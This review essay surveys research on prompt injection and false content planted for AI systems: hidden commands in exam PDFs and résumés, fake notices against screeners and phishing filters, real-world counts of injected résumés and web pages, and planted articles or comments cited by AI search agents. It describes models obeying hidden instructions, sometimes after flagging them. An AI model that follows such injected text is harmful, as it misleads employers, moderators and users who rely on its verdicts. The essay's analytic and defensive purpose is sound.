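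An experiment with exam questions points to the same problem. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) put simple sums in PDFs, along with a command to give a particular answer. When the command called for a wrong answer and was hidden in white text, GPT-4o followed it nearly every time. DeepSeek-V3 didn't follow commands in white text but usually followed the same commands in black. A model that could resist the commands should have done so in either colour, so the software that converted the PDFs probably dropped the white text. Three models that reason at length before answering almost always gave the right answer when the command was hidden, but two of them sometimes followed a visible one.

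The models in this test answered exam questions rather than marking them. A student who hides a command in homework needs the model to misjudge an answer, which may be easier or harder than making it miscalculate 1 + 2. Guo and colleagues also show only one reply for each condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got some of the sums wrong with no injection. When they added a warning to ignore misleading instructions in the file, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly in every case shown, including those with visible commands. Because the warning described the specific attack being tested, this result is weak evidence that a similar warning in a teacher's grading prompt would protect against an unfamiliar attack.

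## Experiments on résumé screeners and moderation filters

An employer can offer only a limited number of interviews, so an applicant's gain from prompt injection depends partly on how many other applicants also use it. Exam grading is different because a high mark for one answer takes nothing away from other students.

### One injector among ten applicants

Baxi and colleagues studied prompt injection with synthetic résumés for an IT support job that required at least five years of experience. They define prompt injection as self-promotional text that adds no qualification but is meant to influence the model's verdict. They injected one sentence, either praise or a command, near the top or bottom of the résumé.

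Each pool held ten résumés written to the same template. In the similar pool, every candidate had five years of experience. In the mixed pool, five candidates had five years and five had ten. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the pools with and without an injection in one résumé, over 100 rounds. The table gives the average number of places gained and, in brackets, the share of injected résumés that rose.

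| Injected résumé | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pool | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Mixed pool, ten years | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Mixed pool, five years | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

The average place in a list of ten is 5.5, so even an injection that always reached first place would gain only 4.5 places on average. It would raise a résumé's rank only 90% of the time, because the résumé already in first place can't rise. In the similar pool, both kinds of text came close to these limits on DeepSeek. The two figures for praise on GPT-4o-mini are hard to reconcile, because if only 7.4% of résumés rose, they would have had to climb at least 8.6 places on average to produce the reported gain of 0.64.

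Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. On DeepSeek, this was true of praise, which gained an average of 2.2 places across both experience groups in the mixed pool, compared with 4.2 in the similar one. But commands were no less effective in the mixed pool, where they gained about 4.2 places, compared with 4.1 in the similar one.

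They also say that injection "occasionally" lifts a weaker candidate above a stronger one, but that word seems too mild for DeepSeek's results. If the model normally ranked the more experienced candidates first, the less experienced ones started in eighth place on average. A gain of 6.5 places would move them to between first and second, ahead of nearly everyone with twice their experience.

### When most applicants inject

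In a second experiment, Baxi and colleagues varied the number of résumés containing injections from one to ten. In the similar pool on DeepSeek, the gain shrank steadily as more résumés contained injections, and the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten did. Injected commands followed the same pattern on GPT-4o-mini, while injected praise had little effect regardless of how many résumés contained it.

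Some decline is unavoidable when the number of places is fixed. Suppose all candidates are equally good and a résumé with an injection always ranks above one without.

| Candidates who inject | Average place of an injector | Gain over no injection | Average place of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0 | none left |

The measured gain falls to zero, but in this example the incentive to inject stays the same. If eight others inject, a candidate who refrains ranks 9.5th on average, while one who joins them shares the top nine places and ranks fifth on average. This improvement of 4.5 places is the same however many others inject. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, because nobody gains when all ten candidates inject, but anyone who stops drops to last place.

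DeepSeek's success rate fell faster than crowding alone would explain. Even with eight injectors, an injection that always worked would move more than half of them up. The model seems to have given the injected text less weight when most résumés contained it, which would also weaken the incentive to inject. Baxi and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the candidates who didn't inject, so we can't tell from their results how much incentive remained. The share of real applicants who inject, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from hireEZ's résumés, matters because injections worked less often as more candidates used them.

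### Rating applicants one at a time

A screener can also rate each applicant separately, so raising one applicant's rating doesn't lower anyone else's. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, had models label applicants as a non-match, a potential match or a strong match. They collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings from 14 fields, paired profiles with suitable jobs by text similarity, and tested a sample of the pairs. An attack counted as successful if the applicant rose by at least one category.

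The injected text took four forms: a command, a repeated list of keywords from the job posting, an invented job, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the models, averaged over four insertion points in the résumé.

| Model | Command | Keywords | Invented job | False notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 8 | 19 | 51 |
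| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 7 | 40 | 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39 | 14 | 29 | 33 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21 | 9 | 17 | 38 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92 | 94 | 97 | 96 |

The false notice worked best on most models, but it was much longer than the command and also contained an instruction to give the top rating. The comparison therefore doesn't show that false information works better than commands.

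More reasoning cut GPT-5 mini's average from 95% to 21%. The high rates at minimal reasoning are odd because they barely vary with the kind of text. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's approach to safety training may be responsible. They ran no control with harmless text added to a résumé, so another feature of the test may have raised the ratings.

Even without injection, the models disagreed widely about who was suitable. On the same 463 pairs, a small DeepSeek model accepted 80% of applicants and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20%. Three people with hiring experience gave the same label to only 20 of 61 pairs, 19 of which they rejected. Models accepted about 5% of those 19 pairs without an injection and 42% with one. This is the study's best evidence that injection promotes unsuitable applicants, although it rests on very few pairs.

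Mu and colleagues also tested two defences. One was an instruction in the operator's prompt to reject anyone who tried to cheat. The other, called FIDS, trained the model to point out unrelated instructions in ordinary text.

| Defence | Average attack success | Applicants accepted when nobody injected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46.2% |
| Added line in the prompt | 32% | 33.7% |
| FIDS | 27% | 35.9% |
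| Both | 16% | 26.8% |

Mu and colleagues report that wrongful rejections rose by 12.5 percentage points with the added line, 10.4 with FIDS and 19.4 with both. They counted a rejection as wrongful if it reversed the undefended model's verdict, and some of those verdicts were probably too generous. The combined defence rejected about two in five of the honest applicants whom the undefended model had accepted. A model that accepts fewer people overall will also promote fewer injectors, so part of the drop in attack success may be due to general strictness. The added line made almost no difference to the false notice, which still succeeded 81% of the time.

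### How a filter differs from a ranker

A filter scores each item on its own, which Al Masoud and colleagues call an absolute assessment, and compares the score with a threshold, such as the level of risk at which a site blocks a post. If 1,000 spammers each have a 40% chance of getting past the filter, about 400 will succeed, and none makes it harder for the others. Having more attackers therefore doesn't reduce each one's gain from injection the way it does in a ranking.

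A filter can err by admitting a harmful item or by blocking a harmless one. A stricter threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a count of false alarms. Spammers want their messages admitted, but someone trying to silence a rival would want harmless content blocked. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make image and text filters flag safe content as unsafe.

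*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) explains that many platforms send uncertain cases to human moderators. An injection that only makes the model less sure may therefore lead to human review. To avoid that review, the injection has to produce a confident wrong verdict.

### Text addressed to the filter

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how an operator can put a moderation policy in the prompt, along with examples of permitted and forbidden content. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) lists prompt injection among the known ways to evade this kind of moderation. Few public experiments have tested injected text in moderated content, and the closest ones test filters for phishing, in which criminals impersonate a trusted organisation to steal passwords.

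Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, imitated the login pages of ten well-known brands and made 2,000 versions by putting each of 25 messages in each of eight places. The four models received each page's code, a screenshot and the web address. Without injected text, all four recognised every page as phishing. The researchers also ran the filters on 250 legitimate websites to count false alarms. All figures in the table are percentages.

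| Model | Attack success, simple prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt | Attack success, with defences | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 75.6 | 61.7 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 6.5 | 25.2 |

The defences marked the page's content as untrusted, gave the model a list of the brands' real domain names and checked the format of its reply. They nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5 without adding false alarms. With Gemma, they cut attack success by less than half, and the filter then flagged a quarter of legitimate sites.

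Koide and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable replies as successes for the attacker. This is right for a system that lets a page through when it has no verdict, but an operator could block such pages instead. Many of the successes, however, were not just refusals or unreadable replies. The most effective family of messages claimed an innocent purpose for the page, such as security training, and succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-5 and 97% on Grok with the simple prompt. A false claim like this needs no command, so it is closer to data injection than to instruction injection.

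Injected text also worked on copies of 25 real phishing sites, with success rates of 52% to 78% under the simple prompt. Koide and colleagues looked for phishing sites that already used this method and found no clear examples.

Injection was much less effective in a test on emails. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) first measured accuracy on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. Accuracy was 95% for GPT-4o, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 88% for Grok-3. The researchers then added a command to the 1,000 phishing emails, and the models passed 4.2%, 1.3% and 12.3% of them as safe, respectively. These rates may include emails that the models would have missed without the command.

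In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o reword 189 phishing emails in polished business English. Claude let through 12.7% of the reworded emails and GPT-4o let through 4.2%. When the researchers added injected text to the same emails, those rates dropped to 2.9% and 1.1%. The injection apparently made the emails easier to catch, much as it had backfired with some Claude models in Paeng's test of earbud recommendations. Such text is a good warning sign because honest senders rarely tell a spam filter that their email is safe. Grok-3's rate, however, rose from zero to 1.6%.

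Koide and colleagues counted unclear replies as successes, while Hasan and colleagues left them out. The studies also used different models, prompts and injected messages, so it isn't clear why their success rates are so far apart.

Neither study shows whether injected text would get hate speech, a fake review or a banned advertisement past a model that works from a written policy. The effects of account history, human review and text inside images posted to a social network are also untested. A reported case of injection aimed at advertisement review comes from the web, not from an experiment.

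### Ordinary evasion

An author can also defeat a filter by disguising the forbidden content, for example by misspelling a banned word. Prompt injection can instead leave the content unchanged and try to change how the model judges it. Ordinary evasion also works on filters that take no instructions. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) found that added words or sentences could get spam past filters built on BERT and GPT-2, two older language models.

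Newer models are vulnerable too. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese platforms before users reported them. A language model rewrote the posts with tricks such as sound-alike characters and coded expressions, then used the filter's verdicts to improve its approach over twelve rounds. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the filter and its harmful meaning stayed recognisable.

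Rewritten posts evaded seven leading models 80% of the time on average. The rate was about 73% for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 89% for GLM 5.1. It also varied by type of content. GPT-5.5 missed 98% of rewritten gambling and fraud posts but 47% of abusive ones. Extra training on real moderation data barely helped three smaller models. A filter could therefore ignore every command in a post and still miss most disguised content. These rates don't show that evasion works better than injection, because the rewriter had twelve rounds of feedback and the phishing tests used fixed messages.

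A model can read hidden text that a person can't see. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse, using optical illusions in which a person can see a hateful message but a model tends to detect only the surrounding scene. Nine models that process both images and text detected the hateful content in fewer than 11% of cases.

### False objections to a verdict

Text can also influence a filter after its first verdict. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, had models classify posts as hateful or normal, then showed the models a false objection from a supposed human reviewer. On one set of posts, the most damaging objections cut GPT-5.1's accuracy from 84% to 63% and Gemini 2.5's from 85% to 44%.

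Most of the models were easier to push towards blocking harmless posts than towards allowing hateful ones. Gemini's accuracy fell from 80% to 34% on normal posts and from 89% to 54% on hateful ones. The misleading text came from the reviewer, not the post, so this wasn't injection by the post's author. If a platform showed users' appeals or complaints to its model in the same way, authors and their rivals might gain similar influence, but Lu and colleagues didn't test that.

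## Counts of injected text in résumés and web pages

In nearly all the experiments above, researchers wrote the injected text themselves, so the success rates don't show how often real authors try injection. Zhang and colleagues looked for injected text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, with names and contact details removed. They flagged 2,030, or about 1%.

The résumés came from two collections. hireEZ sampled 83,277 from its candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and the detector flagged 1.19% of them. The other 113,405, which go back to July 2019, came from several employers' applicant tracking systems, the databases where companies keep applications. The detector flagged 0.91% of these.

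### Two ways to find hidden text

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The first flags any text in the PDF that is smaller than about 4 points, close to the background colour, or nearly invisible once rendered. A language model then reads each flagged excerpt and decides whether it is an attempt to manipulate screening or a formatting accident. Only about 2% of résumés reach the model.

The second detector turns every page into an image and gives a model both the images and the extracted text. The model looks for words that are in the text but not in the images. This takes about 25 seconds and 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.4 seconds and 0.01 cents for the first detector.

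Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés from the recent collection successfully and disagreed on only 361. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These checks imply that 86.1% of the résumés flagged by the first detector contain an injection (its *precision*), compared with 92.7% for the second. The first detector's false alarms were mostly decorative text, watermark fragments and unusual headers. The second sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden.

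Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper first detector for the full count and describe 1% as a conservative lower bound, which is a little too confident. If 14% of the flags are wrong in both collections, only about 1,750 of the 2,030 cases are real, or 0.9%. The number of missed cases is harder to estimate. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no injections, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean some 1,800 missed injections. The overlap between the detectors suggests far fewer. If they made their mistakes independently, both would have missed only about a dozen injections. But both use GPT-5 and look for hidden text, so they probably miss some of the same injections.

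### General-purpose detectors

Three existing detectors did poorly on the same material. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed injections. PromptArmor caught seven of the injections and the 2024 version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught five, and about half of their alarms were false. DataSentinel caught 87, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms were correct, so it must have flagged more than 8,700 résumés.

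PromptArmor and Prompt Guard look for commands, which most injected résumés don't contain. If the 100 cases had the same mix as the rest of the recent collection, only about ten included a command, so catching five or seven may not be a poor result. The test also can't show how much better the new detectors are, because both new detectors had already flagged all 100 cases.

Commands in résumés are difficult for general-purpose detectors too. A one-sentence command is easy to miss in pages of ordinary career history. *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026) tested several detectors on real résumés from the job site Indeed, including 168 with injected instructions. Three of the detectors caught 6% or less. A fourth caught 67%, but more than three-quarters of its alarms were false.

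### The rate over time

In the longer collection, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the recent collection, the share also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The paper's abstract mentions a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but by late 2025 the share in the longer collection had returned to its earlier range.

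Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article for Duke University, reports that the estimated number of injected résumés in hireEZ's matching product rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The share of résumés containing injected text fell by about a third over that period, so hireEZ must have been handling roughly ten times as many résumés overall. The company's detectors therefore have more work to do, but the rise isn't evidence that applicants became more likely to inject text.

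Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the increase in 2024 and that fear of detection caused the later decline, but they didn't test either explanation. Another possible cause of the increase is the revival of a years-old trick, hiding keywords in white text. Fortune reported renewed interest in it in December 2024.

### An old practice and a new one

Data injection made up 90.5% of the cases in the recent collection and 95.7% in the longer one. Applicants most often hid a list of skills. Others hid work experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job posting. Some were already hiding such text in 2019, when few employers could have been using language models to screen résumés. According to HCM Technology Report, hidden keywords date back to the early days of job boards, whose software searched for matching words.

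The 1% figure therefore combines an old way of gaming keyword searches with a newer way of influencing language models. The two are hard to separate because a hidden list of skills can work on both kinds of software, and applicants usually don't know which kind an employer uses. Using the rate before 2024 as a rough baseline, the increase in 2024 was about half a percentage point, and it had disappeared by late 2025.

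Commands are a clearer sign of prompt injection, since a keyword search can't follow them. The published shares imply that about 140 résumés contained commands, or 0.07% of the total. The rate was about 0.11% in the recent collection and 0.04% in the longer one. Commands may be becoming more common, but the two collections also drew their résumés from different sources.

About 60% of the commands combined several techniques, and 28% were simple requests, such as a plea to hire the applicant. Zhang and colleagues found none of the odd token strings that researchers calculate from a model's weights. This fits with applicants knowing little about the systems that screen them, but a detector could also mistake a hidden string of gibberish for a file-conversion error.

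Some applicants who submit injected résumés may not have tried to cheat. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. Max Leaming of the staffing company ManpowerGroup told Dodds (2025, *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*) that recruiters and services that send out résumés for applicants may also add hidden text.

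hireEZ has a commercial interest in the findings. Steven Jiang, a co-author, works there, Chen was its chief AI scientist during the data collection, and the company uses both detectors in its product. The team published its code but can't release the résumés for privacy and contractual reasons. Other researchers can therefore test the method on their own data but can't check the count.

### Why other résumé counts differ

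Other hiring companies have published very different figures. Some appear in *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times article syndicated in The Star. Fortune (2025) reports a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse.

| Source | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Augey and colleagues, at Indeed | Résumés with injected instructions | At least 0.01% |
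| Zhang and colleagues, at hireEZ | Résumés with hidden text meant to manipulate | About 1% |
| Greenhouse, early 2025 | Résumés with a trick aimed at AI | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup | Hidden text in résumés scanned with AI | About 10% |
| Greenhouse survey | US job seekers who admit using injections or hidden text | 41% |

Indeed's figure covers only instructions. The comparable rate at hireEZ is 0.07%, which reduces the gap between the two companies from a hundredfold to about sevenfold. Missed cases may explain some of the remaining gap, since Indeed's figure is a lower bound. ManpowerGroup's 10% may include text that formatting hid by accident. Leaming told Dodds that the share across all ManpowerGroup's résumés was probably in single digits.

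The survey result is hard to reconcile with Greenhouse's own count. If 41% of job seekers regularly hid text, far more than 1% of résumés would contain it. Some respondents may have tried it once, and others may have been thinking of ordinary keywords tailored to a job. The counts from résumés are better evidence of how common the practice is.

If 1% of résumés contained injected text, a job with 200 applicants would attract about two of them. In Baxi and colleagues' experiments on one model, the advantage of injecting text disappeared only when about eight in ten candidates did it, so competition from other applicants who inject text probably does little to discourage the practice at present.

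### Injected text on the web

In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. The researchers searched for phrases common in injected commands, had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection.

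The remaining text included pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts to keep AI agents away, and search promotion, in which website owners tried to make AI assistants recommend their business over others. One elaborate example of search promotion seemed to come from automated search-marketing software. A few pages tried to make an agent steal data or delete files. Google found little sophistication overall.

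Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The study classifies data theft and destruction as malicious and treats search promotion separately, so the increase probably doesn't include attempts to influence rankings. The study gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from only 25 cases to 33. The archive leaves out most social media.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the 27,860 matches. They confirmed 12,075 as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly equivalent to websites).

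Searches of Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for servers, found another 3,312 injections. The table shows the aims of all 15,387 injections. Some had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
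| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

About a tenth of the injections are reputation manipulation, the category closest to an item author seeking a better verdict. It includes 1,040 injections that promote content or products, 502 that demand a positive review and 48 that promote a job candidate. Another 542 tell the model to cite a particular source, nearly all on a single host. A few authors can therefore produce much of the count. Across all aims, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The security company Forcepoint also found the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

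Site operators were responsible for 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied to a platform, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 2% were in user comments. Employers also use hidden commands to catch applicants who let an AI agent apply for them.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to visitors. Roughly half were in *HTTP headers*, information a server sends along with a page. A ranker that receives only the page's text would never process those.

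The injected text often stayed up for a long time. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. The sample leaves out pages whose owners had removed their injections before October 2025, so this figure doesn't mean that injections became more common over the year.

### Comparing résumés with web pages

The web rate of eight pages per million can't be compared directly with the 1% of résumés. Both web studies searched for known phrases, so they would miss hidden keywords and false claims, while most of the résumé cases were data injection. Commands alone appeared in roughly 700 résumés per million at hireEZ. That is still far above the web rate, perhaps because every applicant is competing for a favorable verdict and most website owners have less to gain from one.

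A rising count of hidden text may also have little to do with attacks. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million posts on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. They found 2,281 posts with hidden text addressed to AI agents, or 16 per million, and only 43 of these were attacks. Two-thirds of the 2,281 were notes that software projects had left for their own agents. The overall rate more than doubled between June and September 2026, and these notes accounted for most of the increase.

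Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text because a phrase search had worked badly. Of the 123 matches left after initial filtering, 116 were false positives, mostly coincidental wording or people discussing and testing prompt injection. Phrase searches therefore need careful review, which both web studies included.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the source pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

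| Page format | Model followed the injection | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text followed injections most often, at a rate of 8%. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the command looks like ordinary content. The HTML and full-response formats kept those signs but were too long for some models, which partly explains why models followed fewer injections in them. The snapshots are better evidence that page structure helps, because models rarely failed on them and still followed far fewer injections.

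Spotting an injection didn't always stop a model from obeying it. In six runs, the model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates may not apply to rankers, because the task was to write a summary and most injections in the wider collection tried to disrupt the model, not promote an item. Nakibly and Babo tested a task closer to giving a verdict when they replayed the 43 GitHub attacks on five recent models, giving each model the role of the targeted agent. Four models followed none of the attacks, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest, followed eight. Of the 43 attacks, eight tried to forge the agent's own verdict, and Luna followed four of those.

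### From attempts to changed verdicts

None of these counts show whether injected text changed a real verdict. The hireEZ résumés came without hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test injections on working systems because doing so might have harmed applicants. Kingery notes that people make the final screening decisions at hireEZ, so a higher score from a model might not have led to an interview.

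Individual stories are weak evidence that hidden prompts help applicants. One graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications without a hidden prompt and six from about 30 with one. That difference would be surprising if it were due to luck alone, but she sent the two batches at different times and perhaps to different kinds of employers. People whose hidden prompts failed also have less reason to tell a reporter. Another applicant in The Star's article got five interviews after adding a prompt, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding it.

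A company with its own screening model could measure the effect more directly by scoring each flagged résumé with and without the hidden text. hireEZ's first detector already isolates the hidden passages, so the company could run this test on stored copies without affecting any applicant.

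## Trials on live services and reported incidents

Anyone can test an AI search service by publishing a page and then asking the service about it, as journalists and researchers did in 2026. Outsiders can't rerun a company's résumé screener, and evidence about other rankers, filters and graders comes mostly from incidents in which someone found the injected text.

### A contest that never happened

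Early in 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain heard that people were changing what chatbots told others just by publishing blog posts. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he tried it with an article on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and cited a made-up contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then told people that he was good at eating hot dogs.

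The article contained false claims but no command to a model. Its effect is unusually easy to establish because a chatbot could not have learned about the contest from any other source. An applicant who gets more interviews after adding hidden text to a résumé can't rule out other explanations as easily.

The topic also made the test easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so the article had almost no competition. A page that invents an award for a running shoe has to compete with thousands of others about running shoes. Germain's success shows that a chatbot may rely on a single unsupported page, but not that one page can change an answer on a popular subject.

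### A made-up concept on ten services

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a larger trial on ten live services, four used mainly in English and six mainly in Chinese. They published 27 articles on public platforms, nine each on an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard, and the familiar question of whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each article included distinctive details that the researchers could recognise in an answer, such as a false statistic from a non-existent institute. The articles contained no commands to the models.

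The team then asked all ten services the same questions every day for a week. The table's last two columns count answers only from the day a service first cited one of the articles.

| Planted topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
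| Opinion on junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Over the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail, including the days before a first citation and the services that never cited anything.

Southern (2026), in the Search Engine Journal article *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four English-language tools cited the made-up concept and that the other topics mostly failed. This is accurate for those four tools in the main experiment, where only Perplexity cited the opinion articles and none of the four cited the keyboard.

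In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, including a toy, a bookstore and a television show, and published three posts about each. At least one service cited the posts on nine of the ten topics. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the services seem to have misread. On average, a topic reached about five services. Of 2,100 answers, 32% cited a planted post and 29% repeated a planted detail. Some of the successful topics were products, so the keyboard's weak result doesn't mean that invented products generally fail.

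Competition from other pages probably explains much of the difference between topics. Before the articles appeared, none of the ten services could give specific information about the invented concept, and the first questions were requests for its definition. A search for the concept's name would have found little except the planted articles. People had already written a great deal about AI and programmers, and the planted articles rarely affected answers on that topic. The topics also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition.

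The researchers counted any answer containing a planted name or number, so their count could include answers that cast doubt on the planted detail. Perplexity never repeated a planted detail, although it cited the articles about the concept in 37% of its answers after the first citation.

The publishing site also affected whether and when an article surfaced. In five comparisons of articles about little-known travel destinations, an article on a site that AI services often cited always surfaced before a similar one on a site they seldom or never cited. None of forty articles on the team's own WordPress site was cited within a week. Germain succeeded with one article on his own site, perhaps because his topic had less competition or the services had already encountered his site.

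The team deleted the articles after 11 days, but four days later Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept. Taking down a false post may therefore not immediately stop AI services from repeating it.

Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The company published 13 posts within 28 minutes of payment, and Doubao cited one of them an hour later, repeating planted details. The trial shows that people already sell this service cheaply, but a single purchase on an uncontested topic is weak evidence of what such companies achieve for ordinary clients.

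### Comments that nobody posted

An attacker can add a comment to a page that AI tools already use instead of publishing a new one. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this approach at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A *deep-research agent* runs many web searches for one question and writes a report from the results. Different questions on the same topic often led these agents to the same pages on Reddit and similar sites.

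The researchers considered it unethical to post false comments, so they ran a simulation. They intercepted the search results of three openly available agents, all using GPT-4o-mini. When a chosen page appeared, software added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the search engine's short extract from that page. The added text was a false recommendation and contained no command to the model. The table shows the percentages for 11 topics when the researchers altered one page per topic.

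| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invented entity, all runs | Report named it when search returned the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61 | 31 | 51 |
| STORM | 76 | 37 | 49 |
| OmniThink | 57 | 22 | 38 |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text. Those figures match the last column, which shows mentions rather than citations and covers only runs where the search returned the altered page. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invented entity.

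Even these rates assume that a search engine would choose the attacker's words for its extract, which is usually only about 25 words. A second test avoided that assumption by giving the agents full Reddit threads, with a longer planted passage at the end of up to three threads per topic. The invented entity then appeared in 18% to 31% of reports. Neither test included moderators, who might have deleted the comment before a search engine indexed it.

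The agents also seemed less likely to repeat some claims than others. When the search returned the altered page, Co-STORM named an invented roadside assistance company in 67% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in 30%. These percentages come from small numbers of questions.

For OpenAI's and Google's research agents, the team only examined which sources they cited, as Search Engine Land correctly reports. The study didn't attack either company's products, although 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes the findings as applying to the agents behind tools such as ChatGPT and Google's AI search. About 12% of the citations from Google's agent were to user-generated pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's. Google's agent therefore seems more exposed to planted comments, but how often it would repeat one is unknown.

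After Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov released an early version of their paper, moderators of several online communities reported that people were planting material to influence AI answers, and a forum on medical supplements changed its moderation. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the resulting reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

### Belief without obedience

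The tests by the BBC, Fudan University (Liu and colleagues) and Cornell Tech all used false content that the model treated as evidence. On a strict definition, this isn't prompt injection, because a search service that repeats a false page is still performing its intended task. Ignoring commands offers no protection here, as with the false claims that Caville and colleagues tested. The service would have to check whether other sources support the claim, or decline to answer when only one unknown page does.

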